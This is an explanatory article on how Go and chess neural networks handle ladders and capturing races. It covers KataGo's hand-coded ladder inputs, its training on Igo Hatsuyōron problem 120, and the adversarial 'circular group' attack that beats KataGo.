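Chess networks seem to do something closer to reading. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on the same principles, represents future moves in many tactical positions and relies on them to choose its move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that this look-ahead can extend up to seven moves and follow more than one line of play, although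 it varied greatly with the position. Even if a Go network could do the same, seven moves would cover only a small part of a 58-move chase.

A chess network can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the same chess network would play. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. When they pushed the network away from its tendency toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

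The nearly equal priors of the earlier 20-block Leela Zero network could mean that it never detected the stones in the far corner, or that it detected them but its later layers overrode that signal. The priors alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The patching experiment covers only ladders running in one direction. The network has a separate early channel for each of the other three, because its design does not treat a rotated board as the same position. The researchers also tried to find out how the network computes the patched channel. They traced it to 154 smaller pieces across the first four layers, which together accounted for 31.5% of the effect on the ladder, so most of the calculation remains unexplained.

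They also had to restrict the boards to two starting lengths, because the network judged ladders much less accurately when the chase was shorter or longer. They suspected that long ladders are rare in the training games because players hardly ever play them out. If so, the network's shortcut is not the beginner's rule, which works equally well at any length.

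## KataGo's hand-coded ladder features

David Wu handled ladders in KataGo by having ordinary code read them. The code plays out each chase, counts liberties and gives the network the result as input, along with the positions of the stones. Wu published the KataGo paper in 2019 and revised it in 2020.

The original AlphaGo already used such inputs. According to the input list that a user quoted in MKyle's thread, it received the outcome of a ladder search, the liberties of each group and the captures a move would make. AlphaGo Zero dropped these inputs, and KataGo brought some of them back. KataGo still starts from random play and uses no human games.

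### What Wu tried first

Before KataGo, in 2017 and 2018, Wu trained networks to predict professionals' moves and tried to make them handle ladders. He designed a block that slants the board so that each diagonal becomes a column, then computes running averages along the columns. This lets information about a stone travel the length of a diagonal in one step. He trained a network containing this block solely to mark the stones that a ladder captures, and it solved ladders well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

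A move-predicting network with the same block did not learn ladders. Wu suspected that the training games were the cause. Professionals seldom start a ladder that fails, so a network can infer from a ladder's presence that it works, and computing whether it does would improve its predictions little.

He also trained one network both to predict the next move and to mark stones that could not escape. It learned captures at the edge and other short tactics, but it learned long ladders only when he weighted the marking task so heavily that its move predictions got worse.

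When the network received the result of a ladder search as an input, it predicted moves slightly better than with the double task and handled most ladders. In some positions it still ran from a working ladder, although the input marked the stones as lost. Wu thought the network had no examples of such positions because professionals hardly ever get into them, and he expected self-play to remove the mistakes quickly. He later reported that, as far as he could tell, a program with this input never misplayed common ladders.

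### The liberty and ladder planes

An input plane is a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each point of the board. KataGo's network receives 18 of them, and Wu lists them in an appendix. Seven concern liberties and ladders:

| Planes | Points they mark |
|---|---|
| 3 | Stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties, one plane for each number |
| 3 | Stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, in the current position, one turn ago and two turns ago |
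| 1 | Empty points where a move catches opposing stones in a ladder |

The other 11 planes mark the points on the board, each side's stones, illegal moves, the last five moves, and areas that one side owns no matter how many moves in a row the opponent plays there.

In the ladder from the first section, White has a stone on D4 and Black has stones on C4, D3, E3 and D5. The one-liberty plane marks D4, and the three-liberty plane marks C4 and D5. No liberty plane marks the group on D3 and E3, because it has five liberties. The planes cannot distinguish five liberties from twenty, and they are blank for both groups in a race of twenty liberties against twenty-one. Even so, Wu reported that, as far as he could tell, giving a network liberty counts had removed its blind spots about liberty shortages.

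The two planes for earlier turns show the network what has just changed. If a player plays a ladder breaker, the fleeing stones appear in last turn's plane but not in the current one. Leela Zero's network 266 lacked this information in Dave Sigaty's test, where it ignored a ladder that had just stopped working.

### The ladder-reading routine, step by step

The file *board.py*, from the repository where Wu experimented before KataGo, contains a ladder-reading routine. It uses no neural network and lets the two sides move in turn under a few rules:

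- On the attacker's turn, the attacker has won if the group has one liberty and has lost if it has three or more. If it has two, the attacker tries playing on them.
- On the defender's turn, the defender has escaped if the group has two or more liberties. If it has one, the defender can extend there or capture a neighbouring group that is in atari.
- If the attacker's last move created a ko, the routine counts the group as escaped. (A ko is a shape in which the players could retake single stones forever, so the rules forbid retaking at once.)

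The defender escapes if any one reply works, so the attacker needs a move that succeeds against every reply. When a line fails, the routine takes back the moves and tries the next line.

White is to move, and its stone at D4 has one liberty, E4. No black group next to the stone is in atari, so the routine tries only E4. This gives White two liberties, E5 and F4. Before trying Black's replies there, the routine counts the empty points next to each. F4 has three, so White would escape by getting there. Black therefore has to take F4, and the routine drops E5 from the list. White runs to E5, leaving E6 and F5 as liberties. E6 has three empty neighbours, so Black has to take it.

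The sequence continues up the board with one candidate move for each side until White reaches S17 near the far corner, where either answer works for Black. After White's 29th move, the group has one liberty and it is Black's turn, so the routine returns "captured" without having backtracked.

With the white stone added on Q16, the first 43 moves are the same and end with White at P15, leaving White's group with liberties at P16 and Q15. Neither point has three empty neighbours, so the routine keeps both and orders them with a rule of thumb that puts P16 first. Black plays P16, and White connects to the ladder breaker by playing Q15. White now has three liberties, so this line fails for Black. The routine takes back two moves and tries Black at Q15. White connects at P16 and has four liberties. Black had no second candidate at any earlier turn, so the routine returns "escaped" after playing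 a total of 47 moves.

The ladder plane therefore marks D4 on only one of the two boards. KataGo's network receives the ladder result as an input at D4, so its first layer can use it.

A companion function handles groups with two liberties when the attacker is to move. It tries both liberties and returns the ones that lead to capture. After White runs to E4, for example, Black's move at E5 fails because White escapes at F4, but Black's move at F4 works, so the function returns F4. The seventh plane marks points of this kind.

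### What global pooling adds

KataGo's network can also take distant stones into account through what Wu calls global pooling. In the 20-block network, three of the blocks take 64 of their 256 channels and reduce each to three numbers: its average over the whole board, that average scaled by board size, and its maximum. From these 192 numbers, a further layer computes one adjustment for each of the other 192 channels and adds it at every point of the board. A stone at Q16 can then affect the calculation at D4 in one step.

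The averages and maxima contain no locations, however. If a channel marks white stones, its maximum is 1 whether the stone is on Q16, where it breaks the ladder, or on Q10, where it doesn't. Pooling can help with ladders only if earlier layers have already computed which stones lie on which diagonal.

Global pooling suits questions where the exact location matters less. In a ko, for instance, a player who may not retake at once first makes a threat, which can be anywhere on the board. One of Wu's earlier networks with global pooling suggested distant threats as soon as a ko began, but not otherwise. Wu also expected pooling to help a network choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind.

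### How much the features help

To measure what each technique contributed, Wu repeated the first two days or so of training with one component missing each time and compared the results after the same amount of self-play computation:

| Component removed | Elo | Training needed to reach the same strength, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Policy target pruning and forced playouts | 1,276 | 1.25 |
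| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Mix of fast and full searches | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Game-specific inputs and end-of-game optimisations | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of score and ownership | 1,139 | 1.65 |

Without the game-specific inputs, KataGo was 161 Elo points weaker, so the full version would win about 72% of games against it. Wu writes that these inputs contribute noticeably but account for only a small fraction of the total improvement. Multiplying the six speed-up factors gives about 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply become shares that add up, the inputs' factor of 1.55 is about a fifth of that total and about a ninth of the fiftyfold saving in computation that Wu claims over ELF OpenGo.

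The ladder planes may account for most of the 161 points or for very few, because Wu removed much else in the same run. The network also lost the three liberty planes, the two planes for safe areas, and a number that helps it predict whether the final score is odd or even. The program lost two small optimisations, one that forbids pointless moves in safe areas after a certain number of passes and one that slightly favours passing when playing on would not change the score.

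The run was also short. KataGo used a 6-block network for the first three quarters of a day and a 10-block network for the day after that, so the figure mainly describes small networks. A 40-block network might need the ladder planes less, since Leela Zero's largest network had begun to judge ladders without them, or it might gain more from them, because stronger opponents punish a misread ladder more reliably. Wu's earlier experiment did isolate the ladder input, which improved the prediction of professional moves only slightly. But move prediction is a poor measure of the input's value, since a misread ladder can lose the game in one move.

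### What the features miss

The routine reads only chases in which every attacking move is atari. Players also capture stones with looser moves, which leave the group two liberties but no way out. One is the net, which blocks the escape from a short distance without touching the stones. The routine never tries a net because its attacker plays only on the group's liberties. In a loose ladder, where the attacker allows two liberties along the way, the routine stops at the first loose move and returns "escaped". The planes are blank in both cases, so the network has to judge the position without their help.

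The planes can also mark a group as capturable when good play would save it. The routine only lets the defender extend or capture chasing stones that are already in atari, but a real player may have a forcing move on the far side of the board that places a stone where it can break the ladder.

The planes describe the position being evaluated, so they don't show a ladder that will begin four moves later. They help with such a ladder only if the search reaches its start, where the network gets new planes. Leela Zero would need dozens of playouts there to read the ladder, while KataGo may need only one, which explains why KataGo handled Sigaty's position so much faster.

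Wu also described a drawback of the ladder input. Sometimes it is right to chase a ladder that fails, because the forcing moves along the way kill another group on the far side of the board, as in a famous game that Lee Sedol won. A program with the input searches a chase less when the input marks it as failing, so it finds such moves less often than a program without the input. Wu accepted this because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common.

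### A ladder misread after 500,000 playouts

In December 2021, the forum user sunshower posted a position in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* from a game KataGo had played as Black against Leela Zero. KataGo favoured a move that relied on a ladder that did not work. Sunshower had found the position around June and waited to see whether further training would correct the error. Half a year later, the highest-rated 40-block network still chose the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts, and it detected the failed ladder only when it was too late.

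Another user, Schachus, asked where the ladder was in the picture, and sunshower explained that it came up only a few moves later. The ladder planes therefore did not mark the ladder in the position where the network had to choose its move.

Wu replied that there appeared to be "a deep ladder breaker tactic that is being read incorrectly". He called it "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". The distinction is reasonable because the program misjudged one line rather than ladders of this kind in general. In that line, the ladder's result seems to have depended on a further tactic. If that tactic creates the breaker during the chase, the routine may have returned the wrong answer once the ladder began, though Wu did not say whether it had.

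More puzzlingly, an older network had no problem with this ladder, according to sunshower. It was the last one from KataGo's earlier training run, before volunteers took over the computation. The user asked whether continued training might introduce new blind spots. A single position can't answer that, because a network that is stronger overall can still be worse at particular lines, as happened with some of Leela Zero's networks. But it does show that a higher-rated network may not read everything an earlier one could.

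### Putting misread positions into the training

Wu said he would see whether the position could be a useful training sample, and the thread has no later test. Training on it would mean starting some self-play games from the misread position, or from one a few moves later, because games that start from an empty board rarely reach it.

White may overlook the refutation at first, just as Black does, but each move makes the search more likely to find it. Once White finds it and wins, the correction can spread back to earlier positions, as seems to have happened with ELF's ladders. Starting further along the losing line speeds this up.

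KataGo's normal training already includes positions that good play would avoid. According to Wu, the program tries an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, usually one sampled from the network's move probabilities but occasionally one chosen without regard to them. It then runs a full search of the new position and trains on the result. In 5% of games, it picks an early move from three to ten random candidates and plays the game to the end. Wu added this variety mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing amateurs' games.

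The 2.5% branches would probably not correct a deep misreading, because their training target is the search's estimate of who is winning. If 500,000 playouts miss the refutation, a search of 600 to 1,000 playouts will most likely miss it too, and the network will train on the same mistake. A game played to the end can expose the error.

The choice of starting positions can also improve a whole network. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* is the main network trained further on 9x9 games from many diverse starting positions. Three strong GPUs generated these games over several months. The finetuned network is much stronger on that board than the main networks. Wu has also used specially chosen positions to train KataGo on a famous problem, Igo Hatsuyōron 120, and to defend against circular-group attacks.

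### The newest networks

By August 2024 the volunteers' training run had reached 28 blocks with 512 channels, twice as many channels as the 40-block network of 2021. In 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, gives no test positions or figures for ladders. KaTrain, a program for reviewing games, now comes with KataGo 1.18.1, so users can check positions themselves.

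In the test by Ju and colleagues, the network with Transformer blocks did much better on ladders than the purely convolutional one, which gives some reason to expect progress. Neither network had ladder inputs, though, so the result suggests that transformers are better at working out ladders without them. That may make little difference to a program that already has ladder results in its input.

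### Adding knowledge or learning from the rules

AlphaGo Zero is the best argument for learning from the rules alone, because it won every game against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, even though that version had ladder inputs. Its method also worked for chess and shogi, where a ladder routine is useless. And programmers can supply only the knowledge they have thought of and can express exactly. Wu's routine, for example, misses nets and loose ladders.

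However, learning everything from scratch takes more computation. ELF used about 74 GPU-years and KataGo about 1.4, and the ladder inputs account for part of the difference. ELF still had the ladder weakness after this training. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes that ELF, Leela Zero and similar programs sometimes play a ladder that doesn't work and lose the game because of it. Wu wrote of game-specific inputs that "though AlphaZero succeeds without them, it is also far from obsoleting them".

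The two sides disagree mainly about how far the example of ladders generalizes. Ladders are unusually well suited to hand-coding because they have a precise definition and a program can read one in a few dozen steps. Capturing races are much harder to hand-code. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the 2023 study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, pointed out that strong players think in terms of "fighting liberties", a count that allows for eyes and shared liberties and has no fully rigorous definition. The commenter suspected that a network might therefore learn "a pile of hacks and heuristics that don't always work" instead of a general method of counting. A programmer trying to hand-code the count would also lack a definition to work from.

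For ladders themselves, the case for the input is strong. The routine takes almost no compute compared with a network evaluation, and ordinary ladders come up often enough to outweigh the rare games in which chasing a broken one is right. It is unknown how much a large network still gains from the four ladder planes. Training the same transformer network with and without them, and testing both on ladders of different lengths, would measure this directly.

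## KataGo on Igo Hatsuyōron problem 120

Ordinary code can settle a ladder because each step offers only one or two sensible moves. Capturing races are harder to settle when the groups have eyes, share liberties or depend on fights elsewhere on the board. The best-documented test of Go programs on such a race is Igo Hatsuyōron problem 120, a Japanese problem more than 300 years old.

Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the 183 problems of *Igo Hatsuyōron* in 1713 for his strongest students. Many players consider number 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. The only instruction is that Black moves first, so the solution is the final score with best play by both sides. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group spent about 1,000 hours on it. Three amateurs, Thomas Redecker, Joachim Meinhardt and Harry Fearnley, later took the analysis much further,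 and Redecker publishes it on the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120.

### Two large groups and a tail

The main race is between White's large group on the left edge and Black's large group in the upper right, although the two are far apart.

A long string of black stones, which the analysts call the tail, ties them together. It extends from the lower right, where the players build a *hanezeki*, a rare shape in which one side leaves a string in atari because capturing it too early loses the race. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a string of more than a dozen stones that also cuts White's position apart. In an ordinary game, White would capture it.

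Late in the race, White can capture the tail, which lets both White's left group and Black's upper-right group live. If White instead plays the race to the end, the players trade the two large groups. With good play, the two outcomes are only a point or two apart.

Neither player can leave the race early. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) expresses the limits as the number of liberties of Black's large group. With six liberties, White can capture both the tail and the large group. With seven, Black can play elsewhere only if White has just done so. If the large group still has ten when White must choose, it survives the race and White loses by a huge margin.

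Even small gains of territory affect this count. A move that destroys the opponent's territory inside the race area loses liberties if White captures the tail, and loses points if White plays the race out. Both players therefore have to track liberties and points for the two endings.

### How the ordinary networks did

In September 2019, Redecker, who posts on a Go forum as Cassandra, stepped through the amateurs' solution with Leela Zero and KataGo in *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120*. He let each program search until one move was clearly ahead, which usually took thousands of playouts. Both programs built the *hanezeki* correctly, which surprised Redecker because Fujisawa's group had needed a long time to find that sequence. Both programs then made mistakes that lost the game.

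*AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120* reports that, in the position 78 moves into the solution, Leela Zero gave Black a winning chance of more than 65%, while KataGo gave Black about 15%. Neither found the correct move, and Redecker concluded that neither recognised the main capturing race.

The programs assumed a komi of 7.5 points, but the problem has none. Bill Spight, another forum user, suggested this might explain some of the errors. Redecker thought it made little difference, because a mistake in the race loses far more than 7.5 points.

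### The mistake at move 47

Redecker's clearest example comes when the tail is ten stones long. This is the right-hand part of the board, with X for Black and O for White, and Black to play:

```
16  . . . O . X . O O . . . .
15  . . . . O X X . X X O O .
14  . . . . . . X . X O . . .
13  O O . . O O . O X . . . .
12  . . . . . . . . X X X X X
11  . O . . O . X X X X . O O
10  . . . O . X X O O O O . .
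 9  . . b O . X O O O . X X X
 8  . O X O . X O O X X X O O
 7  . O X O . X O . O . X X O
 6  . O X O . X X O O O X O O
 5  . O X O X . O X X X O O O
 4  . O X O O O O X O X O O X
 3  . O X X X X X . O X X O X
 2  X O O O O O O X O X a O X
 1  . . . . . . O X X X . O .
    G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
```

The tail runs from N3 to J3 and then up to J8. It has two liberties, J9 and O3. Black should extend it to b (J9), but KataGo played a (R2), a local move inside the *hanezeki*.

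White refutes this by taking J9. O3 is then the last liberty of both the tail and the three white stones on P2, P3 and P4. Black could capture those three and save the tail, but White could then play at P3, the middle of the captured space, to stop Black from making two eyes there. Blocking the tail was a losing mistake for White in an earlier position, but it works here because Black has spent a move on R2.

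According to Cassandra, Black's large group is now dead and the game is over. KataGo's search preferred the refutation, J9, for White but gave White only a 43% chance of winning, even with a komi that favoured White by 7.5 points. Leela Zero made the same mistake a few moves later, rating the position at about 50%.

White's refutation, J9 at move 48, comes one move after the mistake, but the capture that proves it works comes much later. In the diagram, Black's large group has 17 liberties. If Black fills none of them, White has to play on all 17, and Black moves in between. White could fill the first at move 50 and the last at move 82, 35 moves after the mistake, or later if White needs preparatory moves. Until the search gets close to the capture, the estimate depends on the value network recognising that the group is dead.

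Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019) gives three reasons why the networks could not do that. Their architecture handles large capturing races poorly, their training had probably never included a *hanezeki* of this size, and they cannot learn during a search. On the last point, the site compares them to a person who reads out one variation after another and remembers only how good each result was.

### One week of training

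Wu thought training on the problem itself could fix the lack of experience, and the other two obstacles might then matter less. He took KataGo's strongest network, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and trained it for one more week on 28 GPUs with nearly the same self-play method as before. He described the experiment in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* (2019).

The main difference was that about 70% of the games began from positions in problem 120. The rest were ordinary games, which kept the network from forgetting normal play. About a sixth of the problem games started from the original position and the others from positions in known variations, most of them from the more than 18,000 on Redecker's site. Wu did not tell the network which moves the analysts considered best.

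He also set the komi for each game to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, with a little random noise. Otherwise a player with a comfortable lead would have no reason to care about one more point. With a fair komi, a single point could decide the game, so the value network had to learn to distinguish very close scores.

In the first day or two, KataGo learned how the *hanezeki* worked and what White gained by capturing the tail. It took longer to learn the fight on the left, because for much of the week it preferred a line that ended in a complicated ko and seemed to win for Black.

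KataGo came to rate that ko so poorly for White that, in self-play, White avoided the *hanezeki* from the start and often lost by five to ten points, until KataGo found the refutation, a white move at L19. In the last two days KataGo began to favour the *guzumi*, a clumsy-looking black move at S13 that Redecker had found years earlier. The *guzumi* is worth only a few points, so it mattered little while the network was still misjudging whether large groups would live.

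After training, KataGo responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It agreed with most of the human analysis and suggested several new moves for White. Most of the problem games started from positions that the human analysts had already explored, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Wu did not test whether a network trained only from the original position would find the same moves.

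### Which solutions changed

Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Yin and Yang (2019)* records how each discovery changed the score. It starts from the solution that Cheng Xiaoliu published in 1988, and uses Japanese scoring:

| Discovery | Score if White captures the tail | Score if White plays the race out |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng's solution, 1988 | Black by 3 | Draw |
| Meinhardt's white move in the lower right | White by 2 | Draw |
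| Redecker's second sacrifice in the *hanezeki* | White by 1 | Black by 4 |
| Redecker's *guzumi* and a move by Fearnley | Black by 6 | Black by 4 |
| Yamada Shinji's white move in the upper left | Black by 5 | Black by 3 |
| KataGo's cut after Yamada's move, 2019 | Black by 2 | Draw |
| KataGo's other new moves, 2019 | White by 1 | White by 1 |

White can choose either outcome, so the amateurs' 2015 solution gave Black a win by three points. KataGo's moves changed that to a win for White by one point, or by two under the area scoring it used. Meinhardt had already refuted the older professional solutions.

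One of the new moves is White's atari on a black stone at move 94, played at D7. Cassandra (2019) reports in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that the move works only at that point in the solution. If Black replies with the natural capture at E5, White sacrifices a stone at B8, Black takes it at C8, and White's move at C9 puts two black groups in atari at once. White's left group then lives, and the whole right half of the board becomes White's territory.

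In some lines, the new network's estimate still changed greatly once the moves were played out, and the network sometimes needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move. When Wu released it, he warned in KataGo's *Igo Hatsuyoron 120 Special Net* that users should not trust its predicted score on this problem, and he advised them to change the komi and watch how the win rate responded.

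### Eleven more months

A French-named volunteer, Karl Defontaines, who posts as Friday9i, continued the training with a 40-block network.

Friday9i ran the self-play training for 11 months, mostly on two consumer graphics cards. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* describes how he sent each new network to Redecker, who looked for positions that it misplayed, and how he then added those positions to the training.

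The retrained networks improved on the 2019 analysis. They played the *guzumi* early, which the amateurs thought was correct, whereas in the 2019 network's analysis Black could delay it. They also found another ko threat for White.

Meinhardt had found a trap in the upper left that led the 2019 network into a triple ko, a position with three kos in which the game can end without a result. The first retrained network still fell into it when Black delayed the *guzumi*. Self-play rarely reached one of the trap positions because getting there took three mistakes in a row. By the end of July 2021, after extra training on such positions, the network handled the trap better.

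Redecker found a more general weakness in June 2021, when he changed the order of moves in the upper left. About half of the self-play games from the new position contained mistakes, and more playouts did not reliably reduce the number. Training on those games made the network much stronger there, but it still made errors. Redecker admits in Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (Ib)* (2021) that some of the moves he first marked as mistakes turned out to be sound.

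The errors were smaller than those of 2019. In one line, KataGo's first choice for White was to draw back in the corner, which turned a two-point win into a two-point loss. In another game, White connected two stones too early, and Black then made a defensive move that took no liberty from White's left group. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 counts Black's mistake as cancelling White's. Self-play has trouble correcting such pairs of mistakes because the result of the game doesn't show that either player went wrong.

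In February 2022 the analysts published a main line of 205 moves. White wins by one point if White made the first move of the game that led to the position, and by two points otherwise, under any of the common rule sets. The network found this line after less than four months of training, and seven more months did not change it. Redecker's site still includes a warning that the analysts may have overlooked a crucial move.

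Redecker has since trained his own networks, first with 60 blocks and later with 28. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that they reach the same best score as Defontaines's network, despite very different training. The results are not fully independent, because Redecker used games against Defontaines's network to find his own network's mistakes. His matches also produced several lines that avoid the main race and seem to lead to the same score.

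### Counting longer races

People can settle some races exactly, however long they are. The simple count from the first section also extends to shared liberties. Suppose neither group has an eye, the attacker has *a* liberties of its own, the defender has *d*, and they share *s* ≥ 1.

The attacker has to fill *d* + *s* − 1 points to put the defender in atari, and must still have a liberty of its own then. Otherwise the defender captures first by taking the last shared point. If the attacker moves first, the defender has made *d* + *s* − 2 moves by then, so the attacker wins if *a* − *d* is at least *s* − 1. If the attacker moves second, the difference must be at least *s*. In antti's example from the first section, *a* − *d* is 2 and *s* is 3, so White captures only when moving first.

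The number of moves needed to fill a large eye can also be calculated exactly. To attack a five-point eye, the opponent places four stones inside it, and the defender captures them with one move, which leaves a four-point eye. The attacker has played three more moves than the defender and must start again. A three-point eye takes three moves to fill, so a four-point eye takes 3 + 2 = 5, a five-point eye 5 + 3 = 8, and a six-point eye 8 + 4 = 12.

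These formulas prove the result of a race whether it takes 20 moves or 200, provided that the liberties are fixed and neither player has a better move than filling them. Müller's *Race to Capture* sorts races by complexity, and only the simpler classes have such a formula.

Problem 120 meets neither condition. For example, a cutting point in White's central position can force White to play an extra move in the main race. It therefore looks like an extra liberty for Black's large group, but it disappears as soon as White captures the tail, so the correct count depends on which outcome White chooses. The analysts' limits of six to ten liberties are a kind of count, but they had to work out hundreds of variations to find them, and the limits apply only to this position.

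In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Spight thinks programs are weak in races largely because they cannot count as people do. The one-week experiment suggests that a network can learn to respond to single liberties in one family of positions, but it does not show that the network learned a way of counting that would work in another race.

### Proving local fights

An exact solver gives a stronger guarantee than a trained network because it must find a winning move for its own side at each turn and show that the move works against every reply. In a December 2025 study, Shih, Wu and colleagues applied such a solver to life-and-death problems, in which one player tries to save a group and the other tries to kill it.

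Their solver reduces the search by identifying a relevance zone, the part of the board on which the proof depends. It does not have to separately examine replies outside the zone that cannot affect the result. On seven problems from a dictionary by the professional Cho Chikun, its answers differed from the book's in two cases. A proof can settle such a disagreement, which a network's estimate of 99% could not.

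The method suits problem 120 badly. The race connects fights in every part of the board, so the zone would cover most of it, and nearly every reply would matter. Proving that a group lives also does not show who wins by a point, which is the question in problem 120.

Exact solvers have solved endgame puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves, so length alone is not the obstacle, but most of the board in those puzzles is already settled. For full games, Wu told Go Magic that the largest solved board is 5 by 5 or perhaps 5 by 6, and that a proof for 7 by 7 is probably beyond current computers. A solver might still settle some of the corner fights in problem 120 once the stones around them are fixed. This would remove some possible errors from the 205-move line but would not prove its score.

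## Circular groups that KataGo believes are safe

Problem 120 is a composed position, and most players will never encounter a position like it. But Go programs can also lose a capturing race in an otherwise easy game because they misjudge how close a large group is to capture.

### Miscounted liberties in Leela Zero

Leela Zero's users collected positions in which the network failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or would be after a certain move. A beginner can check for atari by looking for empty points beside the group (its liberties), but the network has to add up liberties that may lie on opposite sides of the board, which takes many layers. According to Wu, networks count the liberties of small groups well but miscount those of large groups, often ones with many arms.

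A related error is to fill one's own liberties without detecting the danger. The forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* discusses a handicap game between Leela Zero's network 203 and the program PhoenixGo. Leela Zero estimated its chances as high as 90%, but its preferred move filled one of its own liberties to put some black stones in atari. After answering, Black could have made use of a stone that looked dead, and Leela Zero did not find this even after 10,000 playouts. Bill Spight suggested that the program overrated the atari because it threatened a capture, whereas a person would know that it gains a point or two at most and leave it for later.

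KataGo receives liberty counts as input, but only up to three. The network has to compute larger counts itself, and in 2022 researchers found a shape for which it does this very badly.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which they revised in 2023. They trained an attacker program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest network. The attacker learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

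In its tree search, the attacker chooses its own moves with PUCT as usual, but it samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need its weights. The attacker's predictions are exact only when KataGo plays without search, so the attacker tends to underestimate KataGo when it does search.

The attacker's network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, against 40 blocks and 256 channels for KataGo's, and it started from random weights. Such a network would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn little, so the team first trained it against an early KataGo network that played without search. Whenever the attacker won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger KataGo network. Once it reached the strongest one, the team raised KataGo's playouts in steps to 131,072 per move. Training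 took about a million games and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

Before it turned to circular groups, the attacker was winning, at about 220 million training steps, by surrounding a large group with kos and single stones in atari until the group had few liberties left. KataGo would then often fill one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, and lose both. Leela Zero had similar trouble. This attack worked only when KataGo played without search. From about 270 million steps, the attacker mostly used circular groups. Near 500 million, it learned to set traps in which KataGo made its decisive mistake more moves before the capture, and it began to win even when KataGo used search.

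### How KataGo loses a won game

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 playouts per move. The attacker played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacker started a small square group that was dead by normal standards in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

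At move 74 the attacker began to use its apparently dead stones. Over the next hundred moves or so it slowly surrounded the black stones around them, which joined into a ring. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, the attacker completed the encirclement, and the remaining 109 moves could not change the result.

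Once the ring can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe group, it is in a capturing race with the groups inside and outside it. Suppose the ring has eight liberties, the group inside has five, and they share none. KataGo is to move and wins the race because its ring has more liberties. It can play elsewhere three times and still win, because the ring then has five liberties and KataGo is to move. If it plays elsewhere a fourth time, the ring has four liberties against five, and KataGo loses however well it plays afterwards.

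KataGo plays elsewhere because it rates the ring as safe. In most of these games its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, and often fell only one move before the capture.

### Win rates

The attacker always used 600 playouts per move. The researchers varied KataGo's:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
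| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that this KataGo network is stronger than any human from about 128 playouts. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million could be roughly 58% to 84%, and the drop from 82% to 72% may be chance. KataGo also had to run 1,024 search threads to finish those games, and it plays somewhat worse that way than with one thread and the same number of playouts. More search helps, since the attacker won every game without it, but the attacker still won most games against 10 million playouts.

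The attacker plays badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also ran it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. In those games it still predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which must have weakened its play somewhat. But since it lost to a novice and beats KataGo 97% of the time, it is evidently exploiting one weakness rather than playing better Go.

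Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share this weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero at 40,000 playouts and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000, even though it was predicting KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's. These win rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win none of those games.

### People learn the method

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which ran a version of KataGo that the team had not set up and was then the strongest program on KGS. He also won when he gave it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, though a professional with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 playouts per move. Other players have since used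 the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's program FineArt.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) explains to a general audience how the attack works. The player makes a small group with barely enough room to live inside the opponent's area and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely surrounds the program's encircling stones and begins to fill their liberties. A liberty count may make the race look hopeless, but the program tends to ignore it and play small, safe moves elsewhere.

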